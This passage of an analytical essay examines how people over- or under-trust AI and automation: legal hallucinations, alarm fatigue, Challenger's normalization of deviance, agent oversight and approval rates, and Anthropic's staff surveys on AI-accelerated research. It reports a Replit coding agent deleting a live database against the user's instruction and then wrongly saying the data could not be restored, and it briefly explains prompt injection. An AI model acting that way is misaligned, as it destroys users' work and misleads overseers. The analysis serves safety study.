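The vendors and the researchers meant partly different things by "hallucination". Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. A tool can link only to real cases and still misdescribe what a court decided. A lawyer who hears "hallucination-free" and checks only that each case exists will miss that kind of error. The tools have changed since 2024, so these rates are out of date, but the distinction still matters when reading a vendor's claims.

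The study didn't follow lawyers who believed the advertisements, so it can't show that the claims led to bad legal work. The link between belief and harm is more direct in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit in which the lawyer Steven Schwartz submitted research from ChatGPT in 2023 that included invented decisions. He told the court that he had assumed ChatGPT was a kind of search engine and didn't think it could make up cases. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Schwartz had an obvious interest in calling it an honest mistake, but his explanation fits what he did, including asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real.

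Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases involving material invented by AI. By the end of 2025, it listed hundreds of cases. The database shows that the problem keeps occurring, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many court documents people prepared with AI. The true number of cases is also higher than the count because courts and opposing lawyers miss some invented citations.

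Even a complete count would include only cases where a tool invented a citation and nobody caught it before filing. Suppose a tool puts an invented citation in 5% of drafts and lawyers catch 98% of these, so that 0.1% of filings contain one. If lawyers come to trust the tool more and catch only 90%, the number of bad filings will rise fivefold even though the tool hasn't changed. A growing list of cases could therefore reflect less reliable tools, less careful checking or simply more use. Many people in the database were representing themselves, so their mistakes are weak evidence about what lawyers believe.

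### What alarms and autopilots show about safety work

People who operate dangerous machinery misjudged the reliability of automation long before language models existed. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and didn't take control as it crashed an Airbus A320. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

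These accidents connect overreliance to serious harm. It is harder to establish whether a shared belief caused the overreliance, because a crew may miss a fault through tiredness, poor displays or lack of training. There is better evidence that working groups differ in how much they trust machines. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did.

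Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse of automation. Designers often set an alarm to catch nearly every fault without considering how rare the faults are. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs in one of every 1,000 shifts, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of normal shifts. In 100,000 shifts, it will sound 99 times for real faults and 999 times when there is no fault, so about 9% of alarms will be real.

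Operators who tell a new colleague that an alarm is nearly always wrong may be right, but the alarm may still be worth investigating. If investigating an alarm costs $50 and missing a fault costs $2,000, investigating is worthwhile whenever more than 2.5% of alarms are real. Operators who considered only how often the alarm was wrong, and not what a missed fault would cost, would stop using it because of a true belief about its reliability.

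Safety engineers have also tried language models on hazard analysis, which identifies how a system could cause harm. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's analyses of an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand with those of human experts. It concluded that ChatGPT was too unreliable to use without human intervention but, with careful design, might outperform the experts. The model is now several generations old, and the study didn't examine what engineers believed about it or whether anyone built a less safe system as a result.

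Experience can also easily make people too trusting of a model's hazard analysis. As with a missed legal precedent, finding a hazard that the model left out may require redoing the whole analysis, so a proper check takes much longer than reading the list.

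## How do these beliefs affect software security and AI companies' safety decisions?

A hazard analysis is useful only if people act on its warnings, and they easily stop taking a warning seriously when nothing bad follows it. The best-known study of this concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to hold in hot gas at a joint in one of the booster rockets.

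In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers came to accept damage to these seals. The design allowed for no damage, but hot gas had eroded seals on several earlier flights. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, decided the seals still had a margin of safety, and approved the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, because people gradually came to see a departure from the design as normal. As Orange Pill Wiki's *Normalization of Deviance* notes, each small change seemed reasonable by itself. Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures rather than knowingly broken the rules, so nothing made them notice how far their standard had moved.

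The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found a clear warning in the record of earlier shuttle flights. Heat had damaged seals on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. When engineers and managers discussed the cold on the night before the launch, they compared only the flights with damage, which hid the link between cold and damage. Challenger then launched in colder weather than any earlier shuttle flight.

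### Do developers mistake luck for safety?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger thinks that companies are repeating this mistake with AI agents. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, his December 2025 essay on Embrace The Red, describes a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. Models don't follow instructions consistently, particularly when an attacker is involved, but companies increasingly let model output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies relax their checks or stop supervising the agent. In Rehberger's words, they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

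Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. Willison (2025) worried about this problem and asked whether anyone would care about it before it caused economic harm serious enough to make headlines.

The comparison with Challenger isn't exact. NASA's engineers saw damaged seals and explained the damage away, whereas a company that hasn't been attacked may have no warning signs to explain. A closer parallel would be a team that sees its agent ignore an instruction, finds that this caused no harm, and stops treating such lapses as faults. Rehberger also doesn't measure how many companies reason the way he describes.

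### When is a clean record evidence of safety?

A clean record is good evidence that an agent is reliable if the agent has had many chances to fail in the conditions where people will use it, and if someone would have noticed a failure. Suppose an agent has completed 3,000 sessions without deleting anything important. By the rule of three, it probably deletes something important less than once in 1,000 sessions. That may be good enough for a hobby project, but a company planning another 10,000 sessions can't rule out about ten deletions.

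The same record is much weaker evidence about prompt injection. If one session in 10,000 exposes the agent to an attack, and every attack succeeds, the chance of 3,000 sessions without a successful attack is still 0.9999^3000, or about 74%. Someone who initially thought the agent was equally likely to be completely secure or completely defenceless should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it is secure only from 50% to 57%.

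Deliberate tests are far more informative. If testers attack an agent 100 times and it resists every time, they can rule out a success rate above about 3% for attacks of that kind. But an attacker, unlike a rocket seal, can search for conditions in which a system fails, and will reuse any method that works. Attackers also have more reason to search once many companies have given agents access to valuable data.

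An agent's safety record also depends on the people supervising it, so the record stops applying when the safeguards change. Suppose an agent proposes a disastrous command once in 500 sessions and its users refuse nine out of ten of these commands. The company will see about one disaster in 5,000 sessions. If the company then decides that the agent is safe and lets it act without approval, the company should expect ten disasters in the next 5,000 sessions, even though the agent hasn't changed.

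### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how supervision changes with experience, using data from millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Claude through the API. By default, Claude Code requires users to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. People who had used it fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with around 750 sessions.

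Anthropic interprets this as trust building steadily, though it says some users may be adjusting the program to their preferences. The figures can't show whether the trust was justified, because they don't measure how often unsupervised agents caused harm. People whose agents did serious damage may also have quit long before their 750th session, which would leave the most satisfied users in the experienced group.

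Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions, according to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention than reading hundreds of harmless requests. But this works only if they notice a problem in time, and an agent can delete a database in seconds. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds. The longest, about one in 1,000, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

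Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle, which is almost the opposite of Rehberger's complaint. It bases this partly on METR's estimate that a model could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about five hours. But a model can complete a task and still do damage along the way. Anthropic and Rehberger could therefore both be right, if people supervise agents too closely on routine work and not closely enough where a mistake would do serious harm.

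When Claude Code asks for permission, users nearly always grant it. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an approval rate of 93%. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which users approved 97% of individual commands, and argues that users have come to approve them with little or no scrutiny.

However, a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. A careful user might reject all 20, along with 280 harmless ones. A careless user who rejects 3% of requests at random will probably stop at most one harmful request. Both users approve 97% of requests. To tell them apart, a company could insert harmless test requests that look dangerous and count how many each user approves.

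### What one deleted database can show

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had told the agent to stop making changes without his permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent also reported that he couldn't restore the data, but he found that he could. Lemkin published the exchange on X, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

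The Replit deletion alone was enough to show that an instruction in a conversation does not replace access control, and that Replit's setup had let the agent reach live data. Any company with a similar setup had good reason to change it immediately, even if such deletions were rare. Masad announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones, which protects live data even if the agent makes the same mistake again.

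Lemkin's experience can't show how often agents delete databases. Even if someone had counted 1,000 comparable sessions and found one deletion, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 40,000 to one in 180. Nobody published a count, and the story spread because something had gone wrong.

The agent's explanation is also poor evidence of what caused the deletion. It wrote that it had "panicked", but a model generates such explanations the same way it generates other text, so this one may be unrelated to the cause. The commands the agent ran and the permissions it had are better evidence.

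### What happens when defenders ignore AI's findings

Security teams can also trust AI too little. A maintainer who has read about invented vulnerability reports may decide to reject every report made with AI, which is an example of disuse. The harm from that policy depends on how many of the reports are right. At curl, the confirmed share rose from about 5% to about 15% in a year. A project that ignored 100 reports under the same policy would have left about five vulnerabilities unfixed at the earlier rate and about 15 at the later one.

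If one person can find a flaw with a widely available tool, an attacker can probably find it too, whether or not the maintainers read the report. A team that doesn't read AI-assisted reports also won't notice when they improve, so it won't discover that its policy is out of date, much as in the hot stove effect. Maintainers with little time could read a random sample of the reports each month and change the policy if enough of them were correct.

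### Why Anthropic asks its staff

AI companies also use practitioners' opinions to make safety decisions. One concern is that models could speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace. Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this ability, and the company has to decide whether each new model has reached them.

Benchmarks have become less useful for this decision. By the time Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, its models were scoring near the top of most of its autonomy tests, so a high score could no longer distinguish a useful assistant from a model that could replace a researcher. Anthropic instead asked employees who had used the model, and published the results in its system cards, which describe how it tested each model.

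METR considers surveys a flawed but useful addition to other evidence, because they are cheap, cover many kinds of work and are easy to run inside an AI company. They can also address questions that no benchmark covers. Randomised trials are more rigorous but expensive, and they may become more expensive as AI improves, because some participants have to do the same work without it.

| Model | Staff who answered | Main result |
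|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 | Median self-reported gain of 2 times, mean over 3 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | No one said it could replace an entry-level researcher, after follow-up |
| Claude Mythos | 130 | Productivity gain of about 4 times |

A commenter in a forum discussion started by wunan quoted the Opus 4.5 figures, which came from heavy users of the model. People who get the most from a tool are the most likely to become heavy users, so the typical employee may have gained less. The gap between the median and the mean also shows that a few people gave very high answers.

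For Mythos, Anthropic polled staff on Slack. The company wrote that it took the fourfold productivity gain seriously and that the figure matched its own experience. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the figure's meaning is unclear. Taken literally, it could mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as if its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post estimates, with low confidence, that the real gain in this sense was about 1.55 times.

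Anthropic also relied on interviews with the staff involved to explain why Mythos was so much better than earlier models, and it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's admission that this was its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

### What was wrong with the Opus 4.6 survey

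The Opus 4.6 survey mattered most because Anthropic based its decision about the model's abilities mainly on its 16 answers. The company argued that if Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the risk that it would automate research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees that the risk was very low but finds that the survey couldn't establish this.

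The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen this answer. Anthropic could then have reported that no one thought the model had reached the threshold, even though everyone saw a substantial chance that it would.

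Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic was expected to correct this.

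Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose four of the 16 respondents thought the model could replace a researcher, but two of them misread the question and chose the lowest answer. Suppose three others misread it and chose a higher one. Anthropic would then speak to the five people who gave worrying answers, correct the three mistakes, and count two believers instead of four, because it would never speak to the two who chose the lowest answer by mistake. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five people it did speak to, although METR saw only summaries of those conversations.

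The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed stricter safeguards. A heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these problems minor. It was more concerned that people misjudge how AI affects their work, as its trial with programmers had shown, and especially misjudge what a model they have barely used could do with better tools.

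Even accurate answers wouldn't have settled the matter, because AI could speed up research dramatically without completely replacing any researcher. Models might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. METR was confident that the risk was low mainly because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research.

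METR recommends several changes to such surveys:

- more participants, with a record of how long each has used the model
- neutral wording
- an answer such as "<1% chance", or the option to give any percentage
- questions about the value of people's work instead of its speed
- answers from managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased than individual staff.

It also suggests measuring progress more directly, for instance by tracking how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power. Unlike a survey, this doesn't depend on employees knowing how much AI has helped them.

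### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR was able to examine such data later in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

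The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. From October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty widened the range, and an analysis that included other developers' models gave a ratio of 1.4. Anthropic had also progressed relatively slowly for part of the earlier period, which could make the later acceleration look larger.

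Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal Slack polls, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure also doesn't measure overall research progress, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for computing power, and the experiment may find nothing useful.

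Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues in a personal essay, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that the two figures may still be compatible. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better algorithms. If each had contributed half of earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

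Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power).

If computing power for experiments follows its past trend, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, close to the staff's figure of 12.

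This is a good reason not to dismiss the polls, but it doesn't confirm them, because the result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. Tripling the speed of algorithmic progress would take about five times as much labour if labour counted for two-thirds of the formula, and 27 times as much if it counted for one-third. Staff answers of 5, 12 or 27 would therefore all have fitted some plausible version of the argument.

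People who distrusted staff reports also made mistakes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Programmers' overestimates in 2025 were a good reason to doubt Anthropic staff's reports about themselves, but a poor basis for predicting how fast the company's models would improve.

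### How much outsiders can check

Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR has less at stake than Anthropic's employees, and it took no payment from the company apart from free use of its models. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

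How much of the acceleration AI caused is the least certain part. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI by October 2026, but Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Small differences in wording can matter when a safety policy depends on such estimates. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026, a model crosses one threshold if the company observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the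 true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought the company had probably already crossed it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so a company that waits for clear proof that it has passed 2 will probably act late.
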